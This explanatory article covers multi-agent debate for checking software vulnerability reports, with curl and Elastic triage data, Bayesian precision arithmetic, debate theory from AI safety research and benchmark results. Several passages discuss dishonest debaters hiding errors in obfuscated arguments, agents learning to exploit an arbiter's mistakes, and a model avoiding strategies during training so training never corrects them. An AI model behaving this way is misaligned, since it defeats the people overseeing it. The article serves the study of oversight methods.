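# Multi-agent debate for checking security findings

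## Security findings and how a three-role debate checks them

Multi-agent debate is a way of checking claims about software security by having AI agents argue against each other. Each agent is a large language model with an assigned role and, in some systems, tools for reading or running code. One agent argues that a claimed weakness is real and another argues that it is not. A third agent, or a person, reads both arguments and decides. AI safety researchers first proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It is used in security because automated tools now report more possible weaknesses than people can check, and many of the reports are wrong.

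The debate is about a finding, which is an unconfirmed claim that a particular piece of software has a particular security weakness. Some teams use the word more strictly. The Ethereum Foundation's security team, which runs AI agents over protocol code, calls a claim a "candidate" until someone can reproduce the failure (Baxevanis, 2026, *The triage is the product*).

### Where findings come from

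Static analysis tools have produced findings for decades. They read source code without running it and raise an alert wherever the code matches a rule, for example where a number taken from a file determines how much memory the program copies. Language models also read code, but without a fixed list of rules, and they explain in writing what the flaw is, how an attacker would use it and how bad the result would be. Findings also come from bug bounty programmes, in which a company or project pays outsiders for valid reports.

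Reports from outsiders and from language models are now hard to tell apart. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on most phones and computers. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in October that the project had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, and that AI had played some part in every one.

How a finding can be checked depends on where it comes from. In *Refute-or-Promote*, an account of a 31-day bug-hunting campaign with opposed agents, Agarwal (2026) points out that a static analyser's alert comes with the rule that triggered it. A language model's claim has no such rule behind it, and a second model checking it may share the first model's biases from training data.

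### What makes a finding real

A security finding is real only if the flaw exists in the code, an attacker can reach it, and reaching it does some harm. Much of the trouble with current reports comes from findings that meet some of these conditions but not all.

curl supplied a good example in November 2026. Anthropic runs a service called OSS Scanner, which searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and on November 5 it sent curl 45 of them in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' first verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities. Thirty-six were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the matter backwards: its proposed patch would have created the very vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 pointed to a genuine defect and only five to a security problem. A checker who asked only whether the flaw existed would have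 let 36 wrong findings through.

Many findings now arrive with a proof of concept, a small program or input meant to show that the vulnerability can be triggered. Even a convincing one can mislead about whether an attacker could reach the flaw. Baxevanis describes a recurring kind in which the agent builds an internal value by hand and passes it directly to the suspect function. The function fails as predicted, but no real input could produce that value, because every route open to an attacker rejects it earlier.

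The harm a flaw can do depends on who the attacker is. *Agents vs. agents* describes the AI system that Elastic, a search-software company, uses to sort its bounty reports. The system's agent has to determine who would realistically attack, whether that person already has equivalent access, and whether the attack needs an unusual configuration. For example, a flaw that only an administrator can exploit may give them no access they don't already have. Other supposed flaws are intended features. Several parts of Elastic's software make web requests to outside addresses by design, so a report of such requests counts as a vulnerability only if they get around a security control or if users without the right privileges can trigger them.

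Whether a bug is harmful enough to count as a real vulnerability also depends on the project's policy. During 2026 the curl maintainers raised the threshold for their lowest severity level, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year or two earlier. An arbiter that knows the code but not the policy can reason correctly and still return a verdict the maintainers would reject.

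### Why checking is the bottleneck

The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg explained why in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, on daniel.haxx.se. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions were vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. He blamed invented reports written by AI and poorer work from people. An older post on the same site breaks down the first 477 reports, from April 2019 to October 2024, into 73 vulnerabilities, 92 ordinary bugs and 311 that were neither, with one still open. By July 2025, each report took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work, usually to establish that nothing was wrong.

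The 5% figure that people still quote describes 2025. In March 2026, curl began taking reports through the bounty platform HackerOne again, without rewards. *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) put the confirmed share back at 15 to 16% in April, with reports arriving at about double the 2025 rate. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them, as he wrote in *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). In late October, his weekly letter mentioned a stretch of about ten a day. Made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

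Better reports are no easier to check, and if anything take longer. Stenberg noted in 2024 that the worst reports are the quickest to dismiss, while a long, well-written report that is wrong can take a lot of work to refute. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that checking takes hours to days per issue, while the fix itself is usually quick. Because reporters now often supply a good proof of concept, the argument has shifted from whether a flaw exists to whether it matters. He thinks AI systems are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, but says the same of human reporters.

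The company Elastic faces the same pressure. Its programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together, and Elastic estimates that a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical one. The total is about 700 to 1,400 hours in six months, and the upper end is more than one person working full-time. Most of that time goes to reports that the company closes without accepting.

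Google paused part of its open-source bug bounty program on October 1, 2026. It stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities because of a rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which were invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, which quotes the company's post.

The pause of the Internet Bug Bounty often appears in the same list, but it fits less well. This crowdfunded programme for open-source software, run through HackerOne, stopped taking new submissions on March 27, 2026. Agarwal attributes the pause to submissions overwhelming the people who checked them, whereas HackerOne (2026) attributes it to AI-assisted research finding vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could fix them. The programme's rules support HackerOne's account. It paid only for vulnerabilities that the maintainers had already acknowledged, fixed and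 published, so false reports would have reached the maintainers first. The pause is therefore evidence of too many findings, but only weak evidence that too many of them were wrong.

### Precision, recall and base rate

Anyone who checks findings can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong finding accepted as real, which wastes developers' time. A false negative is a real vulnerability dismissed, which leaves users exposed. Suppose 1,000 findings arrive, 50 of them are real, and a checker accepts 80% of the real ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

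| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Dismissed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of findings that are real before anyone checks them, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the checker accepts, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of accepted findings that are real, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Even though the checker rejects nine in ten false findings, most of the findings that reach developers are false.

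If the base rate rises to 15%, roughly the change at curl between 2025 and spring 2026, the same checker accepts 120 real findings and 85 wrong ones. Its precision rises to 59% even though the checker has not improved. Precision measured on one collection of findings is therefore a poor guide to precision on another unless both base rates are known. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because someone who dismissed all 1,000 findings in the table unread would be right 95% of the time.

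Acceptance rates also differ between kinds of weakness within one programme. At Elastic, the historical rate is below 10% for some categories and above 50% for others, and giving the AI system those rates improved its accuracy more than any other change.

### One finding, three roles

Take an invented program that opens image files. A file may contain a comment, and just before the comment stands a two-byte number giving its length, which can be anything up to 65,535. This function reads the comment:

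```
read_comment(file, size):
    buffer = space for 256 bytes
    copy size bytes from file into buffer
```

The code never compares `size` with 256. If a file specifies a 5,000-byte comment, the function writes far past the end of the buffer and overwrites the data stored next to it. An automated scan reports a missing length check that could let a crafted image corrupt memory, and rates the finding as high severity.

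The pessimistic agent receives the code and the finding, and argues that the code is unsafe and the finding is real. (*Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) presents VulTrial, a mock-court system in which this agent starts from the code alone and lists the weaknesses itself.) For each weakness, it has to give a name, a reason and a likely impact. In this case, it argues that the length comes straight from the file, that anyone who can send the user an image controls that length, and that the program will at least crash and may run an attacker's code.

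The optimistic agent argues that the code is safe and the finding is false or harmless. It sees the code and the accusation, which it has to answer point by point. It looks up where the program calls `read_comment` and finds that `open_image` rejects any file with a comment longer than 255 bytes before the call. If the scan attached a proof of concept that passes 5,000 directly to `read_comment`, the optimistic agent can argue that this doesn't show a real file could do the same.

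If the exchange stopped there, the arbiter should dismiss the finding. It would be the mistake that Baxevanis describes, in which a function fails only on a value no attacker can deliver. But many systems allow another round, in which the pessimistic agent responds to the reply. Here it searches for other callers and finds `make_thumbnail`, which reads the comment without going through `open_image`. The optimistic agent concedes that an attacker could use this route, but replies that the program draws thumbnails in a separate process with almost no privileges, so the attacker could do little more than stop a preview from appearing.

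With the code and both sets of arguments, the arbiter could reasonably rule that the finding is valid and of medium severity, recommend that the developers put the length check inside `read_comment` itself, and give the `make_thumbnail` route as the reason. It would also record that `open_image` is safe. VulTrial's arbiter returns similar items for each claimed weakness: a verdict of valid, invalid or partially valid, a severity, a recommended action and an explanation.

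Whether a function counts as vulnerable depends on a threshold set outside the debate. In their experiments, Widyasari and colleagues counted a function as vulnerable only if the arbiter had called at least one weakness valid, rated it high and recommended an immediate fix. Under that rule, the medium verdict on `read_comment` would count as "not vulnerable", even though everyone in the debate ended up agreeing that the flaw existed. A team that worries more about missing vulnerabilities than about wasting hours can set a lower threshold.

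The example also depends on the agents being able to read more than the suspect function, `read_comment`. Both decisive facts, the check in `open_image` and the missing check in `make_thumbnail`, are outside it. VulTrial's agents receive a single function. Given `read_comment` alone, the two sides could only guess about its callers, and the arbiter would have to choose between their guesses.

### Variations in procedure and in names

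VulTrial's agents speak in turn, and a moderator summarises both sides neutrally before the arbiter rules. Agarwal's pipeline runs the two sides in parallel, and neither side answers the other within a stage. In the first stage, the agents attacking the finding see only the claim, not the advocate's reasoning, so that the advocate's framing does not sway them. In the second stage, the pipeline gives the attackers different amounts of information. One gets a full briefing, another only the claim, and a third a selective summary. At each stage, an orchestrating agent weighs both sides' results before the finding moves on.

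*The Prover, The Skeptic, and The Judge*, a post by the pseudonymous practitioner INSERT CHAOS, describes a cheap version of the debate, in which one model plays all the parts in sequence, and a version in which each part has its own model and context. The post offers no measurements, but its author trusts the separate version more, arguing that a model is harder to convince of a bug if its context doesn't include the earlier work of building the case for it. The arbiter in that design can confirm a finding, refute it, or return one of two other verdicts. "Inconclusive" means the evidence is still ambiguous after a real effort to resolve it. "Needs manual" refers the finding to a person when confirming it would require something the system should not do by itself, such as a destructive test.

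The role names are confusing. "Optimistic" means expecting the code to be safe, so the optimistic agent doubts the finding. INSERT CHAOS calls this agent the Skeptic and the pessimistic one the Prover. VulTrial calls them the code author and the security researcher, who correspond to a defence attorney and a prosecutor. Agarwal's "adversarial" track is the optimistic side despite its name, and the "creative" track argues for the vulnerability. Research papers on debate usually call the arbiter the judge, but VulTrial uses that title for a moderator who makes no decisions, and a "review board" modelled on a jury gives the verdict.

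Systems also differ in how strictly they hold an agent to its position. An agent with an assigned side must defend it even if it would conclude otherwise on its own. INSERT CHAOS's Skeptic must argue as hard as it can that the finding is false. VulTrial's code author starts by defending the code but may admit a weakness and propose a fix, as the optimistic agent did with `make_thumbnail`.

### Consultancy, critics and votes

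Several other arrangements assign more than one agent to a finding, and results for them may not apply to debate.

Research on debate usually compares it with consultancy, in which the arbiter hears only one agent argue for one answer. If the consultant argues that `read_comment` is dangerous, the check in `open_image` comes up only if the arbiter thinks to look for it, and `make_thumbnail` may never come up if the consultant argues that the function is safe. The arbiter can question the consultant and read the code, but there is no opponent with a reason to look for what the consultant left out. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore tests what the opponent adds.

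A critic examines another agent's answer or finding and judges whether it holds. No agent has to defend the finding after the critic attacks it. In GPTLens, an earlier system that Widyasari and colleagues describe, one agent proposes vulnerabilities and a second is instructed to criticize them harshly, and the second agent's verdict is final. On the parser, such a critic might find the check in `open_image`, dismiss the finding and stop one step before reaching the open route. Other designs separate the criticism from the decision. In Elastic's triage system, a reviewing agent challenges the first agent's analysis, and the report goes to a person if the reviewer fundamentally disagrees.

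In a discussion followed by a vote, several agents give their opinions of the finding, read one another's, and may revise their own before the majority decides. No agent has to defend a side, and there is no arbiter. If three agents all read `open_image` but overlooked `make_thumbnail`, they would vote unanimously that the finding was false, and none of them would have been assigned to argue that it was true.

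## Why an argument between opposed agents could improve a judgement

An arbiter that hears two agents argue about a finding has to decide how far each argument should change its verdict. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If 20 findings in 100 are real, the odds that a finding is real are 1 to 4 before any argument. The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up when a finding is real, divided by how often it turns up when a finding is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 makes the finding more likely to be real, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

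### What an assigned side tells the arbiter

A pessimistic agent with an assigned side argues "real" for every real finding and for every false one. The likelihood ratio of its stance is therefore 1, and the stance tells the arbiter nothing. The same goes for the optimistic agent's "false", and for a confident tone if the prompt produces that tone every time. (An agent that picks its own side is different, because the choice can carry information.)

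The arbiter can learn only from the support the agents give for their positions. An argument helps if the arbiter can check it and if the side that is right can produce it more easily than the side that is wrong. In the image-parser example, the optimistic agent cited the length check in `open_image`. The arbiter can read that function, and an agent can't point to a check that isn't there. If the agent had argued that experienced developers must have validated the input, the arbiter would have had nothing to check, and the agent could have said the same about any program.

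Suppose that an arbiter working alone accepts 18 of the 20 real findings and 48 of the 80 false ones, which gives it a precision of 27% and a recall of 90%. Now an optimistic agent tries to refute every finding. The arbiter accepts the refutation and dismisses the finding for 70% of the false findings and 10% of the real ones, and these rates are the same whether or not it accepted the finding at first.

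| | Real findings accepted | False findings accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter alone | 18 | 48 | 27% | 90% |
| Agent refutes 70% of false and 10% of real findings | 16.2 | 14.4 | 53% | 81% |
| Agent refutes 70% of both | 5.4 | 14.4 | 27% | 27% |

Calculating with odds gives the same result. The arbiter's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 60, or 1.5, which moves the odds from 1:4 to 3:8. A real finding survives the attempt at refutation 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. An agent's failure to refute a finding is therefore extra evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves the odds to 9:8, a precision of 53%.

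In the last row, the agent is just as persuasive about real findings as about false ones, so precision stays the same and recall falls sharply. The developers would have far fewer findings to read, but discarding 70% of the accepted findings at random would have the same result.

The rise to 53% also depends on the refutations being independent of the arbiter's first view. Suppose the agent still refutes 56 of the 80 false findings, but those include all 32 that the arbiter would have dismissed anyway. Only the other 24 refutations change the result, which leaves 24 false findings accepted and precision at 40%. Agents that share a model may well make such correlated mistakes.

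The pessimistic agent can save real findings by answering wrong refutations. The low base rate makes this difficult, because most refuted findings are false. In the second row, refutation removed 1.8 real findings and 33.6 false ones from those the arbiter had accepted. If the pessimistic agent restores half of the real ones and only a tenth of the false ones, that adds back 0.9 real findings and about 3.4 false ones. Recall then rises to 85.5%, and precision falls to 49%.

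### The debate game

Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect the correct side to have better checkable arguments. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a game meant to give the correct side this advantage. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.

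Debate is a zero-sum game, so each agent can gain by exposing the other's errors. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both are honest. They rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance, and agents with a shared reward could tell lies that agree with each other.

The case for debate depends on the assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, the hope is that the agents will be honest at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. Each would then try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The original paper describes whether the assumption holds in a given setting as an empirical question. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the original paper mentions the zero-sum reward but never formally analyses the resulting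 game. The step from the reward to honest behaviour was a hypothesis in 2018, and much later theory tries to prove it.

In the original game, both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. But in a security debate with assigned opposing sides, one agent is always defending the wrong position.

### From a large dispute to one checkable step

Debate is supposed to help an arbiter who could never work through the whole question. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose the first agent claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are actually 172. It must then say how many lie in the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of its two numbers is wrong, and the second agent picks a half with a wrong count. The first agent then splits its claim about that half in the same way, and after ten halvings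 a single number is left. The agents now disagree only about whether that number is prime, so the arbiter has only had to check ten small sums and has one number to test.

The debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments. That path can stand in for the whole tree because an honest first agent would have defended its answer successfully on any path the opponent chose. For the same reason, the rules are stricter than in ordinary discussion. An agent loses if it drops one argument for another or if its opponent shows a flaw in any one of its points.

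*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large code change that narrows to one factual question. The reviewing agent claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The agent that wrote the code traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, and the coding agent cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without reading the code change.

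Much of a dispute about a vulnerability fits this pattern. A single input that reaches a flaw proves that it is reachable. The claim that it is unreachable covers every route, so one open route refutes it, as `make_thumbnail` did in the parser. Severity and project policy fit less well, because no single line of code settles whether a crash in an isolated preview process should count as a vulnerability.

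### What the complexity result shows

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about an idealised debate. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If an agent gives it a solution to check, it can answer questions in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. A security finding that comes with a working proof of concept is roughly this kind of question. Each further round of argument and reply adds a level to this hierarchy of classes. If the number of rounds can grow with the question's length and both agents play perfectly, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.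 Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

So in principle, debate can settle questions that the arbiter could not answer or check alone. But the theorem assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the arbiter makes no mistakes. It also allows a different arbiter to suit each problem, whereas a security team has to use the one it has. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity arguments as "analogies only". They also list ways in which debate could fail with people. An arbiter may believe whatever it wanted to hear, many weak pieces of evidence may not reduce to one decisive point, and an agent much stronger than its opponent may tell lies that the opponent can't refute.

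The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The arbiter was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the arbiter sided with the honest agent for 88.9% of the images. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one, so the evidence in this experiment was always checkable.

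The liar also had to name its false digit before the first move. When it could instead adapt its claim during the game, the honest agent's success fell to 74.4%. This seems relevant to security debates, where a pessimistic agent might retreat from memory corruption to an information leak and then to a crash as each claim fails. Requiring it to name the flaw, the route and the harm at the start should make a false finding harder to defend. But pixels are much simpler than arguments in words, and a search program chose the moves in this experiment, so the percentages can't be used to predict how well language models would do.

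### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, the second agent has to identify which half of the range contains the error. This is easy for numbers up to 1,024 but may be impossible for harder questions, and that possibility is the basis of the best-known objection to debate.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried debate with people as both debaters and judges, and changed the rules to fix several problems. They had no fix for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

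Their example also uses primes. It starts with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. A dishonest agent claims that the number is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both agents know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The opponent challenges one range, and the dishonest agent divides that range into ten again. If only one claim in ten is false at each level, an opponent that guesses for six levels will find the error about once in a million debates.

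The arbiter can't simply reject every argument that is too long to check, because some are correct. It also can't simply accept every argument in which the opponent finds no flaw.

The same thing could happen with a security finding. Suppose an optimistic agent argues that a flaw is unreachable because each of 200 callers validates the length, and gives a plausible reason for every one. The pessimistic agent may have good grounds to think that at least one of the reasons is wrong, but the rules of the debate require it to name the caller. With software, unlike in a purely verbal debate, it could also refute the argument without finding the faulty step, by crashing the program with a file that an attacker could really send.

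### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem without repeated splitting. One agent writes out its entire argument in steps that a person could check, given enough time. If the argument is false, the error is therefore in a written step that the opponent can see. The opponent names a step that it considers wrong, and the arbiter checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument.

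Writing the explanation for a large code change would take a lot of work, because the author would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that even when an AI system's own reasoning was short, the version a person can check may be far too long for the system to produce.

The protocol also assumes that the agents can accurately predict what a person would say about any step, and that training against each other has taught them to win. To allow for differences of opinion, one version has the agent state how likely a person is to agree with it. If the agent claims that 75% of people would see a serious flaw in a certain study, and the opponent objects, the arbiter asks a sample of people and compares the result with 75%. This works only if small shifts in people's answers can't add up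 to a different conclusion. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step would take millions of answers, so the theorem describes how the work required grows, not a practical procedure. It isn't yet known what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues returns to having a prover split its claim into subclaims, but changes the opponent's task. The prover here may argue for either answer, whereas some security systems use "prover" to mean the pessimistic agent. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, rather than find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It earns a reward only if it gets the direction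 right, and the reward grows with the size of the estimator's error. Later rounds test the estimates against each other, and the last round tests them against human judgement.

Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false and still be certain that the overall claim fails. If the prover picks a subclaim, it will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

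An honest prover must be able to answer all its own subclaims, and its argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. The paper measures this stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. The majority would survive even if a sixth of all the studies were worthless, and ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ raised to the power of the number of levels at which claims are split into subclaims. With three levels, that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug and 1,000 for the chain.

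Arguments about vulnerabilities are more like the chain. An exploit needs every one of its steps to work, and a claim of safety needs every route to be closed, so a single overlooked caller can reverse the verdict. When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the prover's case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but in triage the rejected case may be the case for a real vulnerability, which would produce a false negative. For questions that depend on precise details, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that later protocols could require machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims. Running a proof of concept could serve a similar purpose for many security findings.

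The theorem has further limits. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, and for ten subclaims the bound includes a factor of about a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it uses a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the true answers. Training would have to find the estimator some other way. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so an individual debate can still reach the wrong answer. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed. The corrected version dates from July 2026.

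Barnes, one of the people who first described the problem of obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. But she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

Even a sound protocol would be only one part of an argument for trusting a trained system. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe the other parts for an AI research agent working inside an AI company. A developer would have to show that training had reached an equilibrium, that agents at the equilibrium are nearly always correct, that errors stay rare in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind yet. One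 gap is that a model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Another is systematic error in human judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more generally that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system after its development instead of guiding the reduction of hazards throughout its life.

### Agents that nobody trained to win

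These results apply to agents trained to an equilibrium or close to one. The agents in security debates are usually given only a prompt. It can include an instruction to win, but no reward or penalty changes their behaviour afterwards, so the equilibrium argument is no reason to expect either side to make its strongest case.

Training models to be truthful may pull debaters away from their assigned roles. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required the prompted debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* to keep to one line of reasoning. The researchers were concerned that models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and differ only in wording.

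The absence of a refutation is strong evidence for a claim when the agents are at an equilibrium, because an agent that had a refutation would have used it. It is weaker evidence when the agents are prompted but not trained for debate, because an agent may not have opened the right file. Suppose the optimistic agent in the worked example finds a convincing refutation for only 20% of the false findings instead of 70%. Real findings then survive 90% of the time and false ones 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1 and precision rises only from 27% to 30%.

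Agents rewarded for winning can learn judge hacking, which means gaining the arbiter's approval by exploiting its errors. Prompted agents without this training have an advantage because they have had no chance to learn the arbiter's weaknesses, although they may still write persuasively when they are wrong. They can also produce obfuscated arguments without any strategy. Stenberg's complaint about long, well-written and mistaken reports describes something similar.

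Some of the other conditions are easier to judge. Giving both sides the same model makes them roughly equal in strength, but they may share blind spots. The full written argument that doubly-efficient debate requires may be practical for one function, but hardly for a program with thousands of execution paths. A team can easily ask a model for probabilities, as in prover-estimator debate. But its proof applies only when the prover can't tell those probabilities apart from the truth, and prompting a model doesn't guarantee that.

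Checkability does not depend on training. An arbiter with access to the code can check most claims about it, provided that it actually looks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested prompted agents on programming problems and logic puzzles with five pairs of models. Debate beat consultancy for three pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the arbiter at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the arbiter treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what the Bayesian account would predict.

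No theorem gives the two refutation rates that determined the result of the worked example for prompted agents, so a team has to measure them on findings whose status it already knows. The rate for real findings is harder to estimate because real findings are scarce. If an agent wrongly refutes 10% of real findings, a test with 20 of them will show no wrong refutations about one time in eight, and four or more about as often.

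## Results on vulnerability detection benchmarks

After developers fix a vulnerability in an open-source project, the project's history contains both the flawed and the repaired version of the function. Researchers already know which version is vulnerable, so they can ask a system to label both and check its answers.

Most of the results below come from PrimeVul, a benchmark introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). Its test set has 435 pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text, so the only difference may be one added length check. The system labels each function separately and gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one.

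This task differs somewhat from triage because the system usually receives a function with no finding attached, so one of its agents has to propose the weaknesses. The safe function in each pair is also a version of the vulnerable one that developers repaired, which makes it harder to recognize as safe than most code. A system's error rates may therefore differ a lot between these pairs and a queue of reports.

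### How paired scoring works

For each pair of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, a system can label both correctly, flag both, clear both, or reverse the labels. A system that flags everything has perfect recall and labels half of the functions correctly, but it gets no pairs right.

Common scores such as F1 can hide a method's failure to distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number, and flagging everything in a balanced set earns an F1 of 67%. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) collects examples from published results, including a table in which flagging everything had the best F1 of any method. On JitVul, a paired benchmark, GPT-4o with a plain prompt had an F1 of 66% but got 1% of the pairs right.

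Labelling each function by coin toss would get both labels right for a quarter of the pairs on average, or about 109 of 435. In 2024, GPT-4 got about 13% of the pairs right, even when prompted to reason step by step. A system can score below chance by giving both versions of a function the same label, as GPT-4o did for 84% of the pairs when Widyasari and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step.

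But the coin also reverses a quarter of the pairs. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives a fairer measure, on which both the coin and flagging everything score zero. For N pairs, the result is the same as recall minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of repaired functions that the system flags:

recall − false-positive rate = (correct + both flagged)/N − (both flagged + reversed)/N = (correct − reversed)/N

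### Four versions of one procedure

In GPTLens, VulTrial, MAVUL and AEGIS, one agent proposes weaknesses, a second step challenges them and a last step decides.

*Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2023) introduced GPTLens, the earliest of these systems, for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Widyasari and colleagues later adapted it to ordinary code. In their version, two auditors each name up to three weaknesses, and a critic scores them for correctness (half of the total), severity and profit to an attacker. The system flags the function if the score reaches 5 out of 9.

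VulTrial, the mock-court system, leaves the decision to its separate review board, which reads both sides' full arguments as well as the moderator's summary.

Li, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *MAVUL*, gave their agents access to more code. An analyst can look up which functions call the suspect one, which functions it calls, and the code of any of them. A security architect reviews the analysis, and the analyst revises it until the two agree or have completed three rounds. Li and colleagues made the architect neutral because they had found, though they give no figures, that an opposing one sometimes attacked details of the reasoning even when it agreed with the conclusion, which kept the two agents from agreeing. MAVUL is therefore a discussion with a critic rather than a debate. It also has an "evaluation judge", but that agent is given the right answers and only marks the results.

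In *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a single agent, the verifier, argues both sides of the debate. Before it does, one agent lists suspicious lines in the function, assuming that every input is hostile. For each line, another agent traces where the variables come from and where they go, across files if necessary. The verifier then argues that the flaw is exploitable, argues that it is not, and chooses between the two. Every claim must cite line numbers from the trace. An auditor checks the reasoning and can overturn the verdict only by naming a specific error in it.

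| System | Who proposes | Who challenges | Who decides | Code available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTLens | Two auditors | Harsh critic | The same critic | One function |
| VulTrial | Security researcher | Code author | Review board | One function |
| MAVUL | Analyst | Neutral architect | Analyst, after discussion | The function, its callers and the functions it calls |
| AEGIS | Clue finder | Verifier, arguing both sides | Verifier, subject to the auditor's veto | The function and traces through the whole project |

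### VulTrial's results

Widyasari and colleagues tested VulTrial on all 435 PrimeVul pairs, using the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They compared it with GPTLens and with a single agent that reasons step by step. Both models are now far behind the best available, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The table converts their published percentages into numbers of pairs and adds the AEGIS result.

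| System and model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Correct minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0 | 435 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single agent, GPT-4o | 40 | 43 | 323 | 29 | 11 |
| GPTLens, GPT-4o | 44 | 241 | 122 | 28 | 16 |
| VulTrial, GPT-3.5 | 68 | 40 | 265 | 62 | 6 |
| VulTrial, GPT-4o | 81 | 179 | 125 | 50 | 31 |
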